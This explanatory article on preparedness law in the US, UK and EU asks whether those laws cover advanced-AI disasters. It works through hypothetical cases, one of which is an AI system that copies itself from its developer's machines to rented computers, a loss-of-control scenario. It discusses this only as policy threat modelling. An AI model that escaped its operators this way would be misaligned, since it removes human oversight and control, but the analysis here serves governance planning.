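# Catastrophic-risk preparedness laws and whether they cover advanced AI

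## What preparedness laws do, and why AI raises a question for them

Preparedness laws require governments, and sometimes companies, to get ready for disasters, typically by assessing what could go wrong, writing a plan, training people, stockpiling supplies and rehearsing. Legislators wrote most of these laws with floods, epidemics, industrial accidents, wars and terrorist attacks in mind. Advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also called frontier AI) could cause some of the same disasters in new ways, and perhaps unprecedented ones. Whether existing laws would require anyone to prepare for these disasters depends on how they specify who must do what, for which events, and by when.

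### Duties, powers and kinds of emergency law

A statutory duty is something the law requires a body to do, while a power is something the law allows it to do. Under the first part of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, councils, emergency services and certain other bodies must assess the risk of emergencies and keep plans. Under the second part, the government may make temporary emergency regulations. The difference matters most in years without emergencies. A body that ignores a duty breaks the law, even if nobody enforces it, but leaving a power unused is legal. A government can therefore hold strong emergency powers for decades without working out how it would use them.

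Emergency managers usually divide their work into four stages. Prevention, such as building a levee or locking a laboratory door, makes an emergency less likely or less damaging. American officials often call the part that limits damage "mitigation". Preparedness means assessing, planning, stocking supplies, training and holding exercises before an emergency. Response is the work done during the emergency, and recovery is the rebuilding afterwards. In practice the stages overlap, and budgets often list both levees and fire drills under "preparedness".

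All-hazards law applies whatever the cause of the emergency, while hazard-specific law deals with one kind of danger, such as disease, chemicals or AI. An all-hazards duty can cover an event that no drafter foresaw, but it is so general that a council may fully comply without considering AI. Hazard-specific law can be more detailed. The European Union's rules on major chemical accidents, for example, bind sites that hold listed substances above set quantities. They are easy to apply to a chlorine tank but don't cover anything that is not on the list.

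### Why legislatures impose duties for rare events

Governments can prepare for disasters without a law requiring them to. The argument for a legal duty to prepare is that governments otherwise do too little. The best-known evidence for this comes from American elections.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending in each county on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each vote. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as frequent flooding or a Republican lean, could not produce the result on their own. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, and they estimated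 that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the savings voters were giving up. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with about $49.4 million less damage in the next cycle, or $7.37 saved for each dollar spent. Flood works keep preventing damage after that cycle, so Healy and Malhotra added the later savings, using an interest rate of 4% a year and assuming the works lose 6% of their value a year. Over four years those rates compound to 17% and 26%, and 7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) gives the study's headline figure of about $15 saved for each dollar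 spent.

The $15 figure is an average, and since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would probably save less. More importantly, most of the saving seems to have come from prevention. Healy and Malhotra found that spending meant to improve the response, such as firefighter training and contingency planning, had no clear effect on later damage. The saving came from the remaining programmes, which include flood control. The study's damage figures cover property and crops, so they would not reflect a drill that saved lives but no buildings. The $15 figure is therefore good evidence for building levees, but much weaker evidence for the plans and exercises that preparedness statutes usually require.

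Relief spending won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters may just like receiving money, whatever it is for. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether personal grants for preparing would be popular. Governments also don't neglect every kind of preparation, and Healy and Malhotra suspect that governments may have spent too much on airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

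Their account of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, suggests a more practical reason for putting a duty into statute, which is that legislators can act while the public is paying attention and the duty stays in force afterwards. Congress reorganised FEMA, the federal emergency agency, within about a year of the hurricane. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

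Other explanations do not depend on what voters reward. Richard Posner, a US appeals judge who wrote *Catastrophe* (2004), a book on neglected extreme risks, listed several in *Panic & predictability* (2006), an article about the Indian Ocean tsunami. Politicians serve short terms, and a once-in-a-century event has only about a 4% chance of happening in any four-year period. Officials have too much to attend to, so they ignore whatever falls below some threshold. Countries also wait for richer ones to pay. Yet a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills 2,500 a year on average, and Posner thought warning systems and public education would have cost far less than the losses they could avert.

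Posner's book *Catastrophe* applied the same reasoning to human extinction. According to a 2005 review by the Duke law professor Jonathan Wiener, Posner valued 12 billion lives, half of them in future generations, at a deliberately low $50,000 each, for a total loss of $600 trillion. If the chance of extinction were one in a million per year, that would justify spending up to $600 million a year to remove the risk. The weakness of the method is that it needs a probability, and Posner offered none for abrupt climate change. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, agreed that the four risks Posner studied deserved more effort, but found that the case for each depended on arguments specific to it and that the general method did not hold up well. Posner also set aside super-intelligent machines, because he thought they would need decades of further scientific advance. A statute that listed hazards in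 2004 might well have fixed that judgement in law.

Advocates of legislation use the same logic with less extreme numbers. In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the Federation of American Scientists supported the Senate bill behind the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and compared the more than $16 trillion COVID-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion the White House wanted for preventing the next pandemic. The comparison depends on the assumption that the $65 billion would work.

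When people overuse a fishery or a forest (the "tragedy of the commons"), the damage builds up gradually, prices rise, and societies often respond in time. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that rare catastrophes are different because nobody can learn from experience of them, and that this, more than uncertainty, is the best reason to act in advance. He adds that experts worry about such risks more than the public does, the reverse of the pattern with familiar dangers. If he is right, something other than public demand will have to bring about preparation.

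This does not settle what a legislature should prepare for. In the 2005 review, Wiener pointed out that the lower the probability one is willing to consider, the more catastrophes one can imagine, and that precautions against one disaster can bring on another. A legislature cannot sort through all of them in a bill, but it can order someone to keep looking, compare the risks and publish the results by a fixed date. This remedy is modest, because a duty to plan does not itself provide funding, and a body with no budget can comply by producing a document.

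### The parts of a preparedness law

A full system of preparedness law has eight parts, though one statute rarely contains them all.

1. A scope clause defines which events count, either by naming hazards or by describing a level of harm.
2. An assessment duty makes someone work out how likely and how bad those events are. It may include horizon scanning, the organised search for dangers that have not yet appeared or that are still poorly understood.
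3. A duty to plan and exercise settles who will do what, and tests it.
4. Capability means the staff, equipment, stocks and contracts that the plan takes for granted.
5. An operator duty falls on the firm or laboratory that creates the hazard.
6. A reporting duty makes the operator tell the authorities when something goes wrong.
7. An emergency power lets officials do what they could not do in normal times, such as closing premises or taking over supplies.
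8. Oversight gives a parliament, an auditor, a court or an independent body the job of checking all of this.

The parts depend on one another. If an event falls outside the scope clause, nobody has to assess it, and so nobody plans for it or buys anything to deal with it. Gaps in the later parts are harder to spot. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that duties to report AI incidents presume a government that can trace the cause, contain the system and repair the damage. In a pilot, they rated 13 government capabilities against a library of AI crisis scenarios, some of which involved loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, they rated 12 of the 13 capabilities as indispensable at once, so a government with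 most of them might still fail. The team assigned the ratings itself, rated each capability at most twice and covered only 13 of the 65 on its list, and it treats the numbers as illustrative. The argument about reporting does not depend on these ratings, because an incident report is of little use to an office that cannot act on it.

### Three test cases

Three imagined events put different strains on these parts.

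In Case A, a small group uses an AI model to design or produce a pathogen and releases it. Once people fall ill, this is an epidemic, which public health law covers. But the AI's contribution came months earlier, perhaps in conversations stored on a company's servers. It is unclear whether the law places any duty on the developer, or on anyone else along the way, before people fall ill.

In case B, AI agents run a cyberattack that cuts power across a region for weeks. Human attackers have already reached power systems. The Federation of American Scientists cites the US indictment of Russian intelligence officers over a campaign that gained access to a nuclear power plant. Grid operators and emergency planners are familiar with blackouts, but they may not have planned for one in which the attacker strikes many targets at once and adapts faster than their staff can restore service.

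In Case C, an AI system copies itself from its developer's machines to rented computers but has not yet hurt anyone. Mengesha and colleagues use almost the same scenario to show that a government would have to know in advance who would detect the incident, which agency would be responsible for it, and what legal power could compel a cloud provider to shut the system down. The case is hard to fit under any law worded to require deaths, damage or an obvious threat of them.

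Experts disagree about how likely such events are, though less than public debate suggests. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They largely agree that general-purpose AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, that evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that risk management is improving but still insufficient. They disagree about how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether safeguards will be adequate.

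The evidence is also uneven across the three cases, and it is strongest for cyberattacks. Reports of criminals and other hostile users using AI for cyberattacks have become more frequent and more detailed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong. A blackout lasting weeks goes well beyond those incidents, so case B is an extrapolation from a real trend. On biology, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models provide such help. Experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*,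 a summary of the Report. If an assessment duty required officials to estimate a probability, they would therefore have some evidence to use in case B, rather less in case A, and perhaps no basis for a defensible estimate in case C.

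## Which events the laws cover: definitions tested against AI

Whether a law covers cases A, B and C depends on how its scope clause is worded. None of the definitions below mentions AI, and most are older than any system that could cause these events. Coverage also depends on timing, so the comparison considers case A after an outbreak has begun, case B after the power has failed, and case C when the developer knows that copies of its system are running elsewhere but nobody has been harmed.

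### The American definitions

The Stafford Act of 1988 governs most federal disaster aid to US states. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act describe an emergency as "any occasion or instance" for which the President determines that federal assistance is needed. That assistance can supplement state and local efforts to save lives and protect property and public health, or "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". The definition doesn't specify a cause, so cases A and B fit easily. President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Act for Covid-19 in March 2020, and President George W. Bush declared an emergency for New York after the August 2003 blackout, which no storm had caused.

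Case C depends on what the phrase about averting a catastrophe describes. If it describes the purpose of the federal assistance, a threatened catastrophe is enough. If it describes the purpose of the state and local efforts, federal assistance must supplement some state effort against the escaped system, and few states would have one. The comma before "or" favours the first reading. The President would still have to find that software on rented computers threatened a catastrophe, even though it had not yet damaged anything. The text leaves that finding to the President, who could probably act under the definition but would not have to.

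The Act's other main term, "major disaster", is narrower. 42 USC 5122 defines it as "any natural catastrophe", with examples from hurricanes to drought, or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", if the President judges the damage severe enough. The examples follow the word "including", so other natural catastrophes can qualify. In 2020, Trump approved major disaster declarations for Covid-19 in all 50 states, although the examples include no disease.

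The word "natural" still excludes some events. In 2016, President Obama declared an emergency over lead contamination in the water in Flint, Michigan, but turned down the governor's request for a major disaster declaration because the contamination was man-made and was not a fire, flood or explosion. Case A falls between Covid-19 and Flint, because an epidemic spreads by natural means but people would have built and released this pathogen. Officials might not know for months that the disease was engineered, so the first declarations would probably treat it as natural. Case B is less likely to qualify, since a blackout is not a fire, flood or explosion, however long it lasts.

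The distinction between an emergency and a major disaster affects who can act as well as how much aid is available. According to FEMA's training page *Stafford Act*, the President may in certain circumstances declare an emergency alone, but a major disaster declaration needs a request from a governor or tribal chief executive, who must certify that the state or tribal government and the affected local governments are overwhelmed.

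Title 6 of the code, on domestic security, defines a third term, "catastrophic incident" (6 USC 701). It means a natural or human-caused disaster, including terrorism, that "results in" casualties, damage or disruption on an extraordinary scale. The disruption can affect infrastructure, the economy, national morale or government functions. The definition covers engineered epidemics and blackouts caused by AI if they are big enough, but not an escaped AI system that has done no harm, because the harm must already have happened.

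In 2022, Congress wrote a second definition of "catastrophic incident" in the law on global catastrophic risk that the next section examines. This definition, in the U.S. Code, adds that such an incident "may include" one that may rapidly exceed state, local and private resources, or may interrupt government operations so badly that national security could be threatened. It seems more natural to read these as examples of disasters that have already produced extraordinary harm, in which case the addition changes nothing for case C. But the text does not rule out reading them as additional kinds of incident, in which case potential harm might be enough and case C becomes arguable.

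Public health law uses a narrower test. Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency when a disease or disorder presents one, or when one otherwise exists. Its examples are significant outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks, so case A closely fits the definition. A long blackout could qualify through its effects on hospitals and patients, since health secretaries have declared public health emergencies after hurricanes. Case C involves no illness and no strain on health services that could become an emergency.

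### The British and European definitions

Section 1 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* covers an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in a place in the United Kingdom. It also covers war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views on reforming the Act, reprints the list of what counts as damage to human welfare:

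- loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, and damage to property
- disruption of supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption of communications, transport facilities or health services

Illness brings in case A and loss of energy supply brings in case B, whoever or whatever caused them.

The list is closed. The security minister, Dame Angela Eagle, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July that the cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover affected Britain's GDP because it shut down production completely (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Car production is not on the list, so unless lawyers treated disabled computers as damaged property, a cyberattack could be large enough to affect national output without being an emergency under the Act. The American definition of a catastrophic incident mentions the economy directly, though it requires far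 more harm.

Under section 1, an event can threaten human welfare only if it "involves, causes or may cause" one of the listed harms. The AI system in case C might meet this condition, because a system loose on the internet could plausibly disrupt communications. But the event must also threaten *serious* damage, and the words "may cause" do not relax that requirement. A copied system that only rented more computers might not meet it, while one that officials found probing the controls of a power grid would be much more likely to.

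A minister could resolve this uncertainty without a new Act. Section 1 of the existing Act also lets ministers specify by order that a kind of event counts as an emergency, even if it happens outside the United Kingdom. An order could therefore cover the loss of control of an AI system, including one running on foreign computers. It would settle whether case C counts as an emergency, but not who must respond to it.

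Section 19 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency for Part 2, which covers temporary emergency regulations. The definition closely follows section 1, but the damage must threaten the United Kingdom or one of its nations or regions, where Part 1 refers only to a "place". Section 21 adds that an emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur". Because the emergency is the event that threatens damage, this condition can be met before any damage is done. If the escape itself threatens serious damage, it meets the condition at once. If it does not, the government would need evidence that something worse was imminent.

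The European Union has the loosest definition. A 2013 decision on the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, through which European countries pool help in disasters, defines a disaster as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property, including cultural heritage. Cases A and B clearly meet this definition. Case C probably does too, since a severe impact need only be possible. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the decision, as part of its plans for the EU budget that starts in 2028.

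| Definition | Case A: engineered outbreak | Case B: AI-run blackout | Case C: escaped AI system, no harm yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stafford Act, "emergency" | Covered: "public health and safety" | Covered: "save lives" | Arguable: "avert the threat of a catastrophe" |
| US Stafford Act, "major disaster" | Arguable: "natural catastrophe" | Not covered, except for any "fire, flood, or explosion" | Not covered: "causes damage" |
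| US Title 6, "catastrophic incident" | Covered if large enough: "man-made disaster" | Covered if large enough: "disruption severely affecting" | Not covered: "results in"; arguable under the 2022 version |
| US Public Health Service Act, section 319 | Covered: bioterrorist attacks | Arguable: an emergency that "otherwise exists" | Not covered: no disease or health emergency |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act, section 1 | Covered: "human illness or injury" | Covered: disruption of a supply of energy | Arguable: "threatens serious damage" |
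| UK Civil Contingencies Act, section 19 with section 21 | Covered: illness on a regional or national scale | Covered: loss of energy across a region | Arguable: "is occurring or is about to occur" |
| EU Civil Protection Mechanism, "disaster" | Covered: severe impact on people | Covered: severe impact on people | Arguable, probably covered: "may have" |

### Causes, consequences and possible harm

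Cases A and B are hardest to fit within the definition of a major disaster, which depends on cause. Most of the other definitions describe consequences, which are the same whether a virus came from a bat, a laboratory or a terrorist with an AI assistant. Listing causes can also produce odd results. If AI agents made one substation catch fire, the fire could count as a major disaster if it did enough damage, but if they switched off fifty substations for a month and nothing burned, the blackout itself would not count.

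A definition based on consequences can still miss harms it doesn't list, as the Jaguar Land Rover example suggests. This gap is easier to fix than a missing cause, because a legislature can add the economy to a list of protected interests without predicting which technology will damage it.

Definitions that require harm to have already happened exclude case C. Those that accept a threat of harm might cover it, but none of the seven settles the question beyond doubt. Using the European "may have" wording everywhere would address this, but it would also cover almost anything, since a new chemical, a dam or a software update at a large bank may have a severe impact. The real choice would then fall to whoever decides which possibilities deserve attention. That may be the right place for it, but it means a broad definition offers little assurance that anyone will look at AI.

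The table leaves out an earlier stage of Case A, the months when the group is using the AI model and nobody is ill. Under the British wording, a plot to release a pathogen could already be a situation that threatens loss of life. The US Stafford Act's definition of an emergency could also cover it. At this stage, officials' ignorance of the plot is a bigger obstacle than either definition, because they cannot treat it as an emergency if nobody has told them about it.

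### Whom the duty binds

Coverage also means different things in different laws. The Stafford Act definitions and section 319 mainly determine when an official may declare an emergency or disaster and release help. If case B is an emergency under the Stafford Act, the President may send aid after the power fails, but the definition does not require anyone to prepare for the blackout.

On paper, Part 1 of the British Act does create duties that apply before the harm occurs, as case C requires. Section 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires certain bodies to maintain plans for what they would do if an emergency occurs or is likely to occur. The plans must cover preventing the emergency as well as reducing its effects.

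The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* places duties on the bodies listed in its Schedule 1, which, as of July 2026, has no entry for AI developers, cloud providers or data centres. Category 1 responders have the full set of duties to assess risks and plan. They include councils, police and fire services, NHS bodies and environmental regulators. Category 2 responders have lighter duties to cooperate and share information. They include energy, water and telephone companies, transport operators, and the safety regulators for workplaces and nuclear sites.

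A Category 1 responder's functions determine whether it has to plan for a particular emergency. This works well for the later stages of cases A and B. A hospital trust can plan for a surge of infectious patients, and a council can plan to shelter people who lose their heating. These plans would be useful in an AI-caused disaster even if nobody considered AI when writing them.

The Act works badly for case C. Tracing a copied AI system and getting it switched off are not normal functions of a council, an ambulance service or a fire brigade. A network operator might help by sharing information, but the Act would not require it to plan for the search or the shutdown. The definition could therefore cover the event while the duty falls on bodies that have almost no means of preventing the event.

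Responders in England and Wales coordinate through local resilience forums, which bring together the organisations in each police area. A forum is not a legal entity and cannot give its members orders. The Cabinet Office says the forums were set up in 2004 mainly for local, short-lived incidents, and that funding and participation vary between areas. An AI-enabled attack on several regions at once would strain this arrangement even if every member had met its duties.

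National government has the staff and contacts for case C, but Part 1 places no equivalent duty on it. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, a Cabinet Office report (2026) on the first year of its resilience programme, describes how a lead department, the ministry responsible for preparing for a particular risk, assesses that risk's likelihood and possible severity. Its findings feed a classified national assessment, which the government uses to develop plans for the most severe risks. The Cabinet Office confirms that these national arrangements are non-statutory and rest on ministers' accountability to Parliament. The government could therefore stop assessing national risks without breaching Part 1, though it would still have to answer to Parliament, whereas a council that stopped assessing its local risks would be breaking the Act.

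Other lawmakers have chosen differently. The EU decision that defines a disaster also requires national governments to assess their risks and send the Commission a summary every three years. The 2022 US law also requires a federal assessment.

The British government defends its model by arguing that each risk belongs with the people who know the sector. In her evidence to the Lords committee, Eagle contrasted this with a separate emergency body that would have to prepare for everything without specialist knowledge. The argument is good for floods or animal disease, which departments have dealt with for decades. It is weaker for a hazard that no department has handled before, or that cuts across several departments. A statutory duty would require somebody to look for the missing expertise, though it would not supply it.

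### The 2026 review of the British Act

The government must review the regulations under the Act every five years, and it usually reviews the Act itself at the same time. The previous review, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022), recommended amendment. The current review opened with the call for views, which ran from 14 July to 4 October 2026. The government promised to respond within 12 weeks of the closing date, by 27 December 2026, or explain the delay. It planned to hold further discussions with selected groups in the autumn, and the review is due to report in March 2027.

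One of the review's three stated priorities is whether to bring national arrangements under the Act. The related question covers only the effects that have followed from these arrangements being non-statutory, which respondents may describe in up to 250 words. Such effects are hard to demonstrate for an event that has never happened, so the question suits evidence about Covid-19 or floods better than evidence about AI. A separate question is whether the present definition of an emergency matches the respondent's understanding of one. Neither question mentions AI.

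The call for views also invites suggestions for new responders and for other operators of critical infrastructure that the Act should include. Britain has counted data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, so they could plausibly be added this way. This may not need primary legislation, because section 13 of the Act deals with amending the lists of responders. Eagle told the committee that the government had already added the Met Office and the Coal Authority as Category 2 responders. An AI company added on the same terms would have to share information and cooperate with local responders, but those duties would not require it to keep its own system under control.

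Large changes look unlikely for now. Eagle called Part 1 "solid", though she said the government had an open mind about improvements. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office official responsible for delivering the review, told the committee that the legislation is already general enough to allow a great deal. He added that the work is as much about regulations and guidance as about the Act.

Hargreaves also said officials were considering whether the government should be able to step in when a business is doing something that might lead to an emergency. A business may make decisions that are rational for itself but can lead to emergencies for everyone else, much as a factory may pollute a river. He called the work exploratory and did not connect it to AI. But the idea could matter more for AI than anything in the published questions, because such a rule could apply to an AI developer before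 any harm had occurred, which Part 1 in its present form does not.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?* (2026) on 16 November. Its summary cites a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons. The summary also criticises current plans for treating emergencies one at a time when several could happen together or trigger each other. According to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the committee's recommendations include a statutory footing for local resilience forums and statutory duties for businesses essential to national resilience.

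The duties for essential businesses and the idea Hargreaves described would apply to different firms. An essential business is one whose failure would hurt the country, such as a power company or a food distributor, and a duty on it would help with case B. In case C, the developer may not be essential in this sense, because the country could manage without its product. The danger comes from what the product might do.

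## The US law on global catastrophic risk and what it produced

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the nearest thing in US law to a general statute on catastrophic risk. It requires the federal government to assess dangers to human civilization, whatever their cause, and to plan relief for Americans after a disaster that state and local governments cannot handle. The Act fills about three pages of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It imposes no duties on companies and does not mention AI.

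### From a White House committee to Homeland Security

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) gave nearly every duty to the President, who would have had 90 days to set up a committee of senior officials from across the government. In August the Senate's homeland security committee approved an amended version by voice vote, and it reported that version to the full Senate on 13 December. Ten days later a third version became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act.

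| Provision | Introduced, June 2022 | Reported by committee, December 2022 | Enacted, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | President, with an interagency committee | President, with an interagency committee | Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of FEMA |
| Risk report | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every 10 years | Within a year, then every 10 years |
| Forecast of changes in risk | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
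| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on keeping government running | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relief strategy | Within a year | Annex to federal plans, no deadline | Annex to federal plans, no deadline |
| Exercise | Within a year of an implementation plan | Within a year of the annex | Within a year of the annex |
| Openness | Unclassified report, public strategy | Unclassified report, public strategy | No rule |

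The committee's amendments required recurring reports instead of a single one but removed the deadline for the relief strategy. The enacted text also abolished the interagency committee and instead requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate with senior officials from listed departments and agencies. Section 825 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary new authority only to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. One cabinet secretary cannot give orders to another, so a department with more urgent business can contribute very little.

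The enacted list of officials also omits the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, who were both in the version that the U.S. Senate committee reported. The Secretary may still involve them.

For AI, the most serious loss is probably the review of intelligence collection, early warning and detection. That review would have been the natural place to examine who would notice an AI system copying itself to rented computers (case C), or a group using an AI model to design a pathogen, before anyone fell ill (the early stage of case A).

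Both Senate versions counted a threat only if it could seriously harm or destroy civilization worldwide, or cause human extinction. The enacted definition also includes threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". A regional blackout like case B would probably not set back civilization worldwide, but an AI-run attack on power systems can now count as a threat the government has to consider.

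### The duties in the Act

The first report was due within a year of 23 December 2022. It goes to four congressional committees, two of them on the armed services, and none of them deals mainly with science or commerce. Under section 823 of the U.S. Code, each report must include:

- expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately
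- analyses of the most concerning specific threats, with estimates for each "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether and why the risk will change significantly over the next 10 years
- an account of what limits the assessment, and proposals for improving it

AI falls under the last of the Act's examples of threats, "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". This wording covers accidents as well as misuse, and development as well as use, so it includes a system that escapes from its developer before release, as might happen in case C. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the report that accompanied the bill, does name AI, but it describes the danger as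 AI "being abused", which fits cases A and B better than C. An official applying the Act would start from the enacted wording, which is broader.

Under this wording, the Secretary still decides which threats are the most concerning. The Secretary must consult experts on emerging technologies, but most of them could be experts on gene editing. Leaving AI out entirely, however, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to produce a comprehensive list.

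The Act's other main requirement is that the Secretary add a relief annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans align the work of federal agencies in disasters. The annex must explain how people would get food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation, health care and public safety. Planners must assume that infrastructure has failed in several sectors, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise cannot help much. The failed sectors may include energy, communications and health care. Both Senate versions also listed finance, which the enacted text omits, although planners could add it.

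These assumptions would make the annex useful in case B, even if it was written without AI in mind. Much of it would also help in a severe form of case A. It would do little for case C, since a strategy for feeding and sheltering people does not identify who should find an escaped AI system or have it switched off.

The enacted law kept the duties to hold an exercise and make recommendations. They appear in the U.S. Code as a note under the section on the annex, which is as binding as a numbered section. The head of FEMA must lead an exercise within a year after the annex is added, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year after the exercise. The annex itself has no deadline, so delaying it postpones both the exercise and the report. The Secretary must also recommend further preparations and legal powers to Congress, but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

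The Act also provides no money. The Congressional Budget Office found that the version reported by the committee would not affect direct spending, but it did not estimate the cost of the work that agencies would have to fund from their annual budgets. It also found no mandates on the private sector, so an AI company would not breach the Act by declining to share its test results with the officials assessing the risk.

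### Adding up 30 years of risk

The 30-year estimate matters because a small annual risk is easy to dismiss. Let *p* be the chance of a global catastrophe in any one year. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and the years are independent of each other, the chance of getting through 30 years is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

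1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰

An annual risk of 0.1% gives a 30-year risk of 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. Over a four-year presidential term, the risk is only about 0.4%. A once-in-a-century event, with an annual risk of 1%, has a 26% chance of happening within 30 years. Multiplying 1% by 30 gives 30%, which is too high because it counts a 30-year period more than once if the event happens more than once in it.

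The formula suits volcanoes better than AI. The annual chance of a supereruption is roughly 0.0067%, or about 0.2% over 30 years, and nothing people do is likely to change it much. The risk from AI could rise as systems become more capable, or fall as safeguards improve. Suppose, as an invented example, that it started at 0.1% a year and doubled every five years. The total over 30 years would be about 27%, compared with about 3% if the annual risk stayed constant. A long-range estimate for AI therefore depends more on the assumed trend than on the starting value.

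The Act also contrasts assessing risk "cumulatively" with assessing particular threats, so the estimate should apparently combine all threats. Six independent threats, each with an annual risk of 0.1%, would give a combined risk of about 16% over 30 years. But real threats are not independent. If a group used AI to design a pandemic virus, the event could appear in the estimates for both AI and pandemics, and combining them would count it twice.

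### What RAND assessed, and what it left without a number

Homeland Security and FEMA turned for the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a US research organisation, runs for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. They interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. This choice, which the statute did not require, gave AI its own chapter.

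The Secretary's report was due by 23 December 2023, but the newsletter announcing the study, RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), is dated 31 October 2024, about ten months later. The study may not be the report that the Act requires. Willis and colleagues wrote that their work would help inform FEMA's response to the Act and did not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion. The Secretary could have sent a separate report to the four congressional committees without making it public.

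The team searched research databases by keyword and reviewed unclassified, nonsensitive literature. For each hazard, they traced how it could lead to catastrophe and considered four consequences: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings. They also recorded uncertainties, possible countermeasures and likely changes over the next decade. This method lets readers compare hazards supported by very different evidence. It leaves out classified intelligence and any unpublished tests by AI companies, which may include some of the most relevant evidence on AI.

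Willis and colleagues count more than deaths, which matters for AI. They treat an event that kills relatively few people but brings civil society to a halt as a possible catastrophe. They also include slow harm, such as AI spreading gradually through critical infrastructure until it contributes to a collapse. Including slow harm is a broad reading of the Act, whose definition refers to "events or incidents". A narrower reading would exclude damage that builds up without a single identifiable event.

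The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It found that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, destabilise societies and infrastructure, and possibly disempower humanity. It called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain", because that likelihood depends on human decisions about safety and use, among other things. There was little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to go on, and the uncertainty was too large to determine with any confidence how much the risk would change.

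For several other hazards, their summary does give figures:

| Hazard | Likelihood in the summary by Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Supereruption | About once in 15,000 years |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to more than 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure; strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase |
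| AI-enabled catastrophe | No figure; "deeply uncertain" |

Willis and colleagues explained why they generally did not focus on probabilities. The evidence is sparse for many of the hazards, and AI has no history of catastrophes to count. They thought even structured methods of collecting expert judgements would probably be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks. They also argued that ranking such different hazards by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Describing how each catastrophe might unfold can show where to intervene, even if nobody knows how likely it is.

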